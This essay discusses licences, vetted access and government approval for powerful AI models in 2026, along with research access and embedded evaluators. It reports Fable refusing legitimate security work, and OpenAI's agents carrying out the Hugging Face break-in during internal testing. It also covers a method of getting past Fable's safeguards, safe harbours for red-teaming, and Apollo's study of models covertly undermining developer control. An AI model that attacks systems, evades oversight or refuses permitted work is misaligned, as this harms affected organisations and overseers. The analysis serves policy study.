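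| Someone who downloaded the file from a page that merely linked to them | Infringement | Doubtful, because courts are sceptical of terms that nobody had to accept |
| Someone who got a copy from a third party | Infringement | Probably no claim |

The insurer is in the last row of the table, as is anyone who downloaded a leaked copy of LLaMA. Henderson and Lemley looked for other laws that might help a developer and found little. Under a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, misusing something you may lawfully access does not count as hacking. The US Copyright Office also takes the view that bypassing a model's safeguards does not break the law against circumventing copy protection.

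Some developers weaken their position further by putting the restrictions outside the licence. Alibaba does this with its Qwen models, most of which carry Apache 2.0. Chae and colleagues explain that this licence grants broad rights unconditionally, does not require anyone to accept it, and already lists every condition for passing the work on. Nothing in it therefore makes a separate use policy binding. They propose a revised Apache licence that includes the use policy, which would remove the contradiction between the two documents but could not create a copyright where none exists.

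### Detecting violations and going to court

Even if a licence were perfect, the model's owner would still have to discover violations. McDuff and colleagues call the tools for this "severely lacking". A program that scans code can detect that an application contains a restricted model, but it may not show how people use the application.

Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sought damages or a court order over its terms of use, even for obvious violations. Stable Diffusion's terms, for example, would generally prohibit sexual images of real people made without their consent, yet many people have used the model to make them. Henderson and Lemley doubt that cost is the main reason developers haven't sued, because some are among the largest companies in the world. The companies might lose, and winning might also hurt them, because many collected training data from websites whose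 own terms forbid it. A ruling that such terms are binding would help the people suing them.

In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that used altered open models to make such images. The suit relied on California's unfair competition law, not on a model's licence. No developer appears to have sued over a behavioural-use clause since then.

In March 2026, the coding company Cursor launched its Composer 2 model without saying what it was based on, which led to a public dispute over a different kind of condition, a requirement to credit the original model. According to Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation*, a developer spotted an identifier in the product's output within a day and traced it to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Kimi's licence requires companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to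 credit the model prominently. Moonshot first raised concerns about a violation, then, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), congratulated Cursor and said the company was using Kimi through an authorised commercial partnership.

The episode suggests that a licence can matter to a company with a public product and a reputation to protect. But anyone can see whether a product credits Kimi, while a ban on a use such as predicting who will commit a crime is much harder to police. In this episode, the evidence was found by luck.

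### The open-source objection

Open-source advocates object to these licences even if they work. The Open Source Initiative maintains the standard definition of open source, which forbids a licence from discriminating against any field of activity. Its 2024 definition of open-source AI keeps four freedoms from the free-software movement: to use a system for any purpose, study it, share it and share modified versions. BLOOM's licence does not grant the freedom to use the model for any purpose.

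Part of this dispute is over the word "open", which supporters of OpenRAIL like because people can share and alter the models much as they would open-source code. Opponents of use restrictions also have a practical case. Programmers build software from many parts, and each part that comes with its own list of forbidden uses adds terms that apply to the whole. Some parts can't be combined at all. The GPL, a major copyleft licence, does not let anyone add restrictions to work derived from GPL code, so nobody can put a RAIL licence on such work. Ai2 first released its Dolma training dataset with restrictions on use, then dropped them, which allowed it to publish the Olmo models trained on that data under Apache 2.0.

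Restrictions can also cover research that the people who wrote them would welcome. For example, repeating the COMPAS experiment on reoffending scores with BLOOM might breach the clause against predicting crime, even if the aim was to expose bias. Chae and colleagues reply that explicit policies help researchers know what they may do. This is true when a clause has a research exception, as the one on medical advice does, but a flat ban gives a cautious university a reason to avoid the experiment.

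McDuff and colleagues defended the licences in 2024 partly as a stopgap, because developers can restrict a new model immediately while legislatures take years. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses to forbid than leave it to companies, some of which use the same terms to keep competitors away. Their argument is stronger for widely recognised harms such as abusive images, which a statute can forbid whatever model people use, than for a limitation specific to one model, like the weather forecaster's. Legislatures are unlikely to pass a law about that.

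### What a licence can still do

The best defence of these licences is that they can deter large organisations even when a lawsuit might not succeed. Contractor and colleagues point out that these organisations have lawyers who check the terms of software before staff may use it, and who would rather obey a restriction than risk expensive litigation. If a bank's lawyers see even a 5% chance of losing a $20 million case, the expected cost is $1 million, and the bank may well choose another model.

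The studies of dropped labels don't refute this, because they cover public code from all kinds of programmers, not the decisions of corporate legal departments. They suggest many smaller developers are not worried. If the bank's other model is Qwen or R1, the licence has changed which model the bank uses without preventing the use, so it protects the first developer's conscience and reputation more than it protects the bank's customers.

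A licence also gives people outside the courts a reason to act. Chae and colleagues suggest that sites such as Hugging Face should let users report violations, and that the sites should remove models repeatedly linked to documented misuse. They also suggest requiring people to acknowledge the safety information before downloading. If that step included accepting the licence terms, it would fix one of the legal weaknesses, because a person who clicks to accept has a contract with the developer. But it would not create a contract with anyone who later gets the file from that person.

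## Access for approved users and uses, and who approves them

A developer that keeps the weights on its own computers can choose its users, monitor what they do and cut off their access. From June 2020, OpenAI admitted developers to GPT-3's API through a waiting list and reviewed the products they built before letting them launch. In November 2021 it dropped the waiting list in the countries it served, saying that progress on safety had made this possible. Vetting returned in 2026 for models that had become very good at breaking into computers.

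### How a user gets approved

Suppose a water company wants its security team to use the version of Gemini that Google has adapted for cyber defence. The company applies through its Google Cloud account team. Under Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google then checks the company's security history and record of ethical conduct. The company must also accept limits on use. Its staff may run authorised attack simulations, take software apart to see how it works, and analyse malware, but only for defence or academic research.

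Each team member must log in individually, using a method that resists phishing. The company may give access only to its own security staff, must track how they use the model, and may not share or resell access.

The developer can also monitor use. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes automatic filters that check the model's output as it appears. In higher-risk cases, they can pause an answer while a larger model reviews the whole conversation. If that model classifies the answer as disallowed, the user never sees it. OpenAI may then review the user's other conversations. A defender and an attacker can ask the same question about a piece of software, and sometimes only their other requests tell them apart.

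This means customers give up some privacy. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* sets a default of 30 days for keeping what customers send to Mythos models, which is awkward for a company that has promised its own clients that it will store nothing. Anthropic is preparing a system that would instead run the checks on data the customer holds.

A developer can close an account if it finds misuse, or it can avoid giving users direct access at all. In August 2026 Anthropic began putting Mythos 5 inside security products that return only a particular result, such as a suggested repair. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that customers cannot ask the model for an attack. This design enforces a stated purpose far better than a licence does. But a list of flaws is useful to attackers too, so the safeguard depends heavily on whether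 customers own the code they submit.

Vetting also gets harder as a programme grows. By June 2026 Anthropic had admitted about 200 organisations. Suppose each gives access to 20 people, and each person has a one-in-20,000 chance per year of misusing the model or having a login stolen. That would mean one incident every five years on average. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will eventually need such tools. With 200,000 organisations, the same assumptions give 200 incidents a year. A developer can shut down a stolen login but can't recall leaked weights. Even so, a developer running a programme of that size would rely mostly on monitoring and much less on its choice of users.

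### Four restricted launches in 2026

| Model | First users | Permitted use | Evidence of danger | Later access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April | 11 outside partners and over 40 other organisations | Finding and fixing flaws in important software | Found thousands of serious flaws, mostly without human help | About 150 more organisations in June, then successors for vetted users |
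| GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 June | About 20 organisations | No single use | Found parts of an attack on browsers but did not complete one | Public on 9 July |
| Astra's advanced cyber features, 1 September | A small group, including the US government | Protecting critical infrastructure | Found and used two unknown flaws in a test | OpenAI planned to widen access in stages |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September | Cyber defenders | Defence | Can find, confirm and repair critical flaws by itself | Public on 13 October |

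Anthropic's case for restricting Mythos Preview was the most detailed. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the access programme of that name, reports that the model had found unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser within a few weeks. One, a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

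A company has an interest in describing its product as powerful, but outsiders broadly agreed that Mythos Preview was. The security firm XBOW had ten experts test it and called it a major advance. According to The Decoder, the model missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen security benchmarks and concluded that the model was much better than its predecessors at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a known flaw. A later version of Mythos was the first model to solve AISI's simulation of an attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

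The first partners included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. In June it added organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them providers of power, water or health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said at the time that, to the company's knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards good enough to offer Mythos-level abilities to everyone. Within days, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with safeguards, to the public. The statement and the release are easier to reconcile if one separates strong safeguards from precise ones. Fable refused security work that could serve either attack or defence, which also kept those abilities from honest users, many of whom complained. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply to Anthropic for one of three levels of access.

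OpenAI had at first given access more freely. When it launched GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for defenders of critical infrastructure, it was already giving thousands of verified developers some extra security features, Neowin reported. It had also planned an open launch for GPT-5.6 Sol and limited the model only because the government asked. OpenAI's own test results for Sol were mixed. Sol roughly matched Mythos Preview on one test of writing exploits while producing a third as much text, and it found flaws in Chromium and Firefox. But it did not build a complete working attack by itself under the conditions OpenAI tested, so it fell short of the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy.

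Astra was the first model OpenAI planned to release that reached the critical level. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Astra used two previously unknown flaws during a test built around 20 known ones. OpenAI therefore planned to release the model but keep its advanced security features for a small group of defenders, whom it did not name. It had also trained Astra to refuse more improper security requests, and in one evaluation Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for Sol. Astra still did not refuse the other 8.5%, and a model that refuses more improper requests will probably refuse more legitimate ones too.

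Google published less about danger. *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026) mostly presents evidence that the model is useful. For example, the security company Wiz used Argon to find a serious flaw in hospital software that runs around the world. Google gave trusted defenders a version without the usual limits on security work. Thirteen days later, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

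"Vetted access" covers two different policies. For Sol and Argon, it meant a 13-day delay, which is long enough to catch a badly designed safeguard but too short to repair much of the world's software. For Mythos and Astra's security features, the restriction had no end date, but the public could use the same model with some abilities blocked. The second policy is much closer to releasing a model only for stated purposes, and it withholds far less than keeping the entire model private would.

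### Benefits to defenders, and leaks

About 50 organisations used Mythos Preview to find at least 10,000 serious flaws in under two months, or about 200 each. Anthropic says confirming and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them. It has gradually moved its support towards repairs, and in August it offered $35 million in credits for work on open-source software. Nobody has published an estimate of how many attacks the programme prevented.

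Defenders outside these programmes can be worse off than if the models had no safeguards. Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model during the July break-in because Anthropic's models had refused to help. This is a good reason to approve users before an emergency, because defenders have little time to apply during an attack.

The evidence on leaks is poor. Anthropic's updates on Glasswing in June, August and October mention no approved user who misused Mythos or passed on access, but a developer's own announcements are a poor source for such cases. Some misuse would also be hard to recognise. For example, an employee with permission to look for flaws could find one and quietly sell it without doing anything that looks unusual on the developer's computers.

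### The government enters the process

Mythos alarmed officials in Washington. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directed agencies to set up a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and gave the director of the National Security Agency the power to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Within 60 days, the agencies were also to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers could:

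- ask whether a model is covered;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it;
- choose those partners together with the government.

A draft in May had allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press. The final text says it does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. Just Security argued that Trump could not have imposed one anyway without a law to rely on, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt.

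Before the arrangement existed, the administration restricted access using export-control powers, which normally govern what may leave the country. On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. To be sure of complying, the company switched off both models for everybody.

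Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter contained no details, but that the company understood officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. As far as Anthropic could tell, this amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The company said this method had revealed a few minor, already known problems that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also find. It also said that no tester had found a general way to defeat Fable's safeguards, and that recalling a model over one narrow method would stop nearly every new release in the industry, since all safeguards have such gaps.

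Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford and former security chief at Facebook, made the same objection more bluntly. After reviewing an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable, he said that other public models, including Chinese ones, also posed any risks it showed. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody" in cybersecurity believed the action had a factual basis (ABC News, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, 2026).

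Stamos's objection about marginal risk is persuasive for the demonstration he reviewed. It doesn't settle what an attacker could do after completely defeating Fable's safeguards, because they would then have access to the same model that Anthropic gave only to vetted users. Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually find a general method of defeating the safeguards. The government may have had better evidence than it shared, but Anthropic had received only a verbal account, so neither the company nor the public could judge how strong the evidence was.

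OpenAI then released Sol on 26 June to about 20 customers that the administration had approved, and said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. According to The Stack, Bloomberg reported that the customers used Sol through Amazon's cloud service. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". Quartz (2026) reported that on 8 July the administration allowed a general launch, which began the next day.

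Anthropic's models were available again by then. With the government's approval, the company restored Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) dates the end of the suspension to 1 July, by which time Fable had been unavailable for 19 days.

The administration reportedly completed its voluntary arrangement in early August but did not publish it. By October outsiders still did not know which models it covered, who could read it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Google says it took part with Argon.

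Dean Ball and others had predicted that "voluntary" would not mean much. *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) called the order an involuntary approval system in practice and cited the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. A company can still decline in theory, but OpenAI got its request two weeks after a competitor's product disappeared in one evening, and refusing would have been risky.

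### Bills in Congress

Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law that makes the process open, fair and based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) similarly argues that Congress should allow temporary restrictions, provided that the government discloses them and companies can challenge them in court. It names the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts.

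By 4 December there were three major proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), and none was law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in what else they require:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
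- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to others. It could also lead to limits on how fast models' abilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Anthropic had circulated a bill of its own, which Politico published in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered this too weak.

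When officials are slow or unsure, requiring approval for a model has a different effect from letting the government block it. If a regulator with 20 staff receives 40 applications, an approval rule keeps the unexamined models off the market, while a blocking rule lets them out. Approval therefore suits people who fear an irreversible release, while blocking suits those who fear that officials will never answer. Only a decision before publication is useful for downloadable weights, but blocking afterwards is a much more reasonable substitute for hosted models because the company can withdraw them.

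Under any of these proposals, a company in Anthropic's position in June would at least have known which office was responsible. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained that the government had hired no experts for this work and was running an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" (PYMNTS).

### A developer that tried to exclude two uses

In a dispute with the Pentagon that began before Mythos, Claude's developer, Anthropic, sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

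Other developers accepted broader terms. OpenAI signed an agreement for classified work the day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress. Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", as quoted in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. If a model card gave that as the intended use, it would exclude almost nothing, since the customer could choose any lawful use.

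Two federal courts have ruled differently on designations made under different laws. In August 2026 a court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

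The majority's reasoning matters beyond this case because a developer can enforce conditions on a hosted model through its ability to change the model or switch it off, and that same ability makes an army reluctant to depend on it. A general might reasonably worry that a company could disable a tool during an operation. But without that ability, Anthropic could have relied only on a contract with a customer whose classified work it could not inspect.

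The dispute also shows that a private company can do little to hold a state to a stated purpose. Anthropic could refuse to sell, but it suffered heavily for trying to set terms. If the public wants to prevent mass surveillance by AI, a law would be more dependable because it would apply whichever company supplied the model. Until Congress passes one, a developer's refusal may be the only limit.

### Power over rivals, critics and foreign users

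Whoever approves users and uses can help friends and hurt opponents. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. It also imagines a president who holds back one company's model while allowing the release of a model from a competitor his family has invested in. The public might never find out about either, because the rules are secret.

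These examples are hypothetical, but there is already evidence for parts of the argument. The California court found that the government had retaliated against a company for its speech. Foreign users lost Fable on 12 June because of their nationality, whatever they were using it for. A hospital in Lisbon or Nairobi that relied on Fable would have had nobody to appeal to. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI companies to consider whether they now need ways to check where their users are from.

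There is less evidence that the government used approval to favour one company over another. OpenAI waited 13 days for a general launch, and Anthropic's models were offline for 19. Anthropic suffered more, since it had to withdraw a product people were already using, but two cases with different facts can't establish a motive. The James Madison Institute fears that officials could quietly trade approval for changes in what a model tells people about politics. It wants testing through CAISI to stay voluntary. That avoids the danger of abuse, but gives the government no way to stop a developer that ignores a bad result.

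Developers have the same kind of power, and they held it first. Anthropic chose which companies would get Mythos Preview, and its choices included established security firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. A start-up competing with them had to do without it. Forlini reports that OpenAI regards sales to cyber defenders as a critical source of revenue, so the company decides who is trustworthy in a market where it also wants customers. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body, with members from business and government, might eventually be better placed to do this work.

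An approver can publish its criteria, give written reasons, decide by a deadline and allow appeals to somebody else, as is familiar from other kinds of licensing. None of this requires a developer to publish weights. These remedies would have helped Anthropic in June and would help a start-up that Anthropic turned down. Some secrecy is justified, because a published test for cyberattacks would tell developers how to pass it. But the government could keep the test classified and still publish the rules.

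Open-weight models, which anyone can download, limit an approver's power too. In computer security, they trail closed models by about half a year, so being refused a closed model leaves a user only about that far behind. That gap matters a lot to a security company and much less to a schoolteacher. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American restrictions could drive foreign customers to Chinese developers, who publish many of the best open-weight models. These models give users abroad some protection against being refused access, but only as long as Chinese companies keep publishing them.

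### The decision to publish is also one company's

People who favour vetting can reply that open release also lets one party decide for everybody. When Zhipu published GLM-5.3, it decided that every hospital, bank and ministry in the world would face attackers who had the model. Those institutions had no say, and no later government can reverse the decision, whereas a badly run approval process can at least be reformed.

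This is a fair answer to anyone who describes publication as leaving the choice to the public, but a publisher's power differs from an approver's. Zhipu decided once, for everybody, and then lost most of its control over the model. It cannot cut off a newspaper that criticises it, demand a new concession next year or give a rival's customers a worse version. Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government can decide again with every application and every new model. An approver is a greater danger to critics and competitors because it can single them out, while a publisher is a greater danger to people whom a stranger might attack with the model.

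Whether the approver's power is justified depends on what the model can do. It is hard to justify for a model that adds little to what people can already download, because restricting that model protects almost nobody. But if a model could help an amateur start a pandemic, even a secretive and biased approver would probably be better than publishing the model, which can't be undone. Most of the models restricted in 2026 fall between these cases, and for them it matters a great deal whether the approver has to explain its decisions.

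## Can research be done without open release?

Developers already approve some users for cyber defence and biomedical work, and they could approve scientists in much the same way. A company would keep its weights private and let anyone with a serious research question apply to study the model. This would give researchers some of what they want from open release without giving criminals the weights. How well this compromise works depends mainly on who judges the research and whether anyone else can repeat it.

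### A review board for research proposals

In a May 2022 post, *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a board to review requests for research access, with members from universities, companies and civil society. They objected to each developer setting its own release policy. At the time, EleutherAI and Meta favoured broadly open release, OpenAI offered the public an API, and Google and DeepMind had released only papers about their largest models.

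A developer would first announce which models it was offering and which research on them it considered most important. Researchers would reply with a two- or three-page proposal explaining what they hoped to learn, what kind of access and how much computing power they needed, and how they would limit any harm. Results from a smaller model would strengthen their case. At least three board members, including the developer, would then judge the proposal's scientific merit, importance and ethics. The board's chairs would recommend approving, rejecting or deferring it, and the developer would make the final decision.

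Reviewers could also negotiate over the kind of access. If a university group asked for the weights of a closed model to measure how much medical text it had memorised, the reviewers might suggest that the developer run the test and send back the results. Liang and colleagues note that this gives the developer strong oversight, but somebody at the company has to handle every request. This arrangement also doesn't suit research in which each answer determines the next question.

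They expected shared norms for releases to develop from many separate decisions, each about a particular researcher, purpose, model and moment, much as case law develops from judges' rulings. They did not try to write one rule for all releases.

Such a board would suit a researcher with a definite question better than one who is exploring. Pythia reports three surprises found while checking its models, which a proposal could not have promised. Reviewers might also see little merit in a proposal to repeat someone else's experiment, because the idea would not be new.

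The board's workload looks manageable. Based on the count by Dong and colleagues, roughly 6,000 papers a year use a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. If one in ten needed special access, the board would receive 600 proposals a year and need 1,800 reviews, far fewer than large AI conferences organise.

The developer's final say is a bigger problem. A company whose model reveals medical records has a reason to refuse the group most likely to prove it. Under the proposal, outsiders could see that the company had overruled the board, but the company would face no other penalty. Liang and colleagues hoped that discussion would change some developers' minds and feared that a board without developers would achieve little.

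In 2024, researchers seeking better access to closed models were still proposing review boards, among other measures. The companies that offered research access decided for themselves which researchers received it.

### GPT-4chan and the limits of a stated research purpose

In June 2022, the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher released a video about a model he called GPT-4chan. He had fine-tuned GPT-J, EleutherAI's open-weight model, on more than three million threads from /pol/, a 4chan message board full of racist, antisemitic and misogynist abuse. Someone else had already published the dataset. He then used bots to publish over 30,000 of the model's posts on the board in a few days, without telling users they were talking to bots.

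Kilcher also published the model on Hugging Face, along with code for running it but not the code for the bots. The Gradient reports that people downloaded it more than 1,400 times before Hugging Face removed it, and that several posted copies elsewhere. Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before the release, but the site could not yet limit downloads to approved people.

Percy Liang and Rob Reich, two of the people who proposed the review board, circulated a letter condemning the deployment. By 5 July, 360 people had signed it, including researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta. The letter accepted that someone could have good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, such as learning to detect it, but objected to Kilcher's use of the bots to deceive people.

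Kilcher called the project a prank and said that users of the board expected bots and foul language. He challenged critics to name a harm that existing models could not have caused. This argument about marginal risk has some force, because GPT-J and the dataset were both public. But the project had taken about three months, and anyone who downloaded the result could skip most of that work. Andrey Kurenkov also points out in The Gradient that a lack of documented harm a few days after release proves very little.

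Kilcher also claimed a scientific result. GPT-4chan scored slightly higher than GPT-J and GPT-3 on the multiple-choice part of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. He described the model as more truthful than GPT-3.

Kurenkov explains why this was misleading. All three models did worse than random guessing, because a model that learns from people's writing also learns their mistakes. Suppose every question has four options, so that guessing scores 25%, and a model that repeats misconceptions scores 20%. If fine-tuning makes the model forget what it learned about two-fifths of the questions and guess instead, its score rises to 22%, and it looks more truthful even though it has lost information. On the written part of the test, an irrelevant answer counts as truthful, so a model that rambles can also do well. Kilcher later said he had wanted to expose a flaw in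 the test, which would have been a useful finding, but Kurenkov knew of nowhere that he had presented it that way.

If Kilcher had needed a board's approval, he could honestly have stated a research purpose, because he had at first planned a paper on whether his bots could pass for people. Other researchers have trained models to produce hate speech so they could improve the software that detects it. A board that looked only at the topic and the training data would have had trouble telling his project from theirs.

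Asking Kilcher what he planned to do with the model would have been more useful. Training it on the posts was defensible. Sharing it with researchers who applied would probably have been acceptable too, and Kilcher asked researchers to contact him for the records of his bots' conversations. Posting to thousands of people who had not agreed to take part was harder to defend. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher, said that no ethics board for research on people would have approved it.

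A board could not have stopped him, because he had downloaded an open model and needed nobody's permission to use it. If GPT-J had been available only through an API, its developer might have noticed an account producing 15,000 abusive posts in a day and closed it. Whoever approves a purpose in advance therefore also needs a way to check what the researcher does later, which hosted access allows.

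### Research that a developer might not approve

Some of the most valuable research embarrasses the company whose model it examines. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies' terms of use discourage such research. The terms typically forbid people to bypass a model's safeguards or make it produce hate speech, but researchers have to try both to find out whether the safeguards work.

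Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. Most of the researchers wanted to stay anonymous, but the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, did not. He and Gary Marcus had reported that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account used for the work, without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, and the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars. Midjourney also told users in its terms that if they knowingly infringed copyright at its expense, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

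Suspension can be serious for researchers who need the same account for their other work. Longpre and colleagues say that some researchers choose milder tests than they would like, share findings only with close contacts, or wait to see what happens to others. They also report a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helps a researcher get into its access programmes. They base this on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. The evidence leaves out people who gave up on such research altogether, so it does not measure how much work the terms prevented.

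Researchers concentrated on OpenAI's models and Meta's Llama 2. They could run Llama 2 on their own machines, so no company could suspend their access. Open weights protect critics' independence and give them deeper access to the model.

Longpre and colleagues propose two promises that would give users of hosted models some of the same protection. In one, a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue anyone who tests its model in good faith and follows published rules. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, usually keep the details private for about 90 days, and avoid harming users or reading other people's data. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic reserved for themselves in 2024.

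Under a technical safe harbour, the company would also make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and would reinstate any it wrongly suspended. It might let universities and nonprofits choose the researchers and hold them responsible for misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar part in giving researchers access to Meta's social media data. A company unwilling to let others choose could instead offer a transparent appeals process, preferably with independent reviewers.

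These promises would protect researchers based on what they do, so a student with no connections could rely on them. They would not protect a prankster who did what Kilcher did, because good-faith research must avoid harming the public.

OpenAI saw an early draft of the paper and extended its existing legal protection to academic research on model safety. In a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, several of the paper's authors say that Cohere also allowed deliberate stress tests of its API, though without explicit legal promises. They considered the scope of both policies somewhat ambiguous.

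A company's promise not to sue researchers may now matter less than its promise not to close their accounts. Longpre and colleagues worried about American laws on hacking and on bypassing copy protection, but Henderson and Lemley later thought these laws were unlikely to help developers. A company can still close an account without going to court. Its promises also could not protect researchers from criminal law, for example if testing an image generator meant producing illegal pictures.

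A safe harbour would also do little for someone who wants to study one of the models restricted in 2026, because it protects people who already have access. It would not let those people see inside the model either. When a chatbot refuses a request, an outside tester often cannot tell whether the model declined, a filter caught the question, or the app cut off the answer.

### Outside examiners inside the companies

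In September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies promised outside examiners much deeper access. The July break-in at Hugging Face had strengthened the argument for such access, because OpenAI's agents carried out the attack during internal testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught this. Apollo studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, and it wants to be an embedded evaluator itself.

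Anthropic began with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees have company equipment and desks at Anthropic's offices. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people or reveal commercial secrets. Anthropic wants evaluators to examine this material and give the public their reasoned conclusions.

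METR's first results show how well that works. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR, which took no payment, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed staff about 15 times, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. It estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

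METR published a criticism of Anthropic even though the company had the right to redact its review. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers could not check much of the reasoning. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and said that much of the hidden material had several plausible interpretations. Scientists would most like a second team to examine the data when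 it is this ambiguous, but here they have to rely on METR's judgement.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. Their tasks differ considerably:

- **Apollo Research** has six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are examining whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice if they did.
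- **METR** is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation.
- **Goodfire** is analysing the models' internals.

Goodfire's work most resembles fundamental research, and it gives outsiders a kind of access that Michaelov and colleagues had not found for any closed model. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but they are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

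The agreements also limit what the assessors can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, writes that OpenAI's general principles for such work include time to fix problems before publication.

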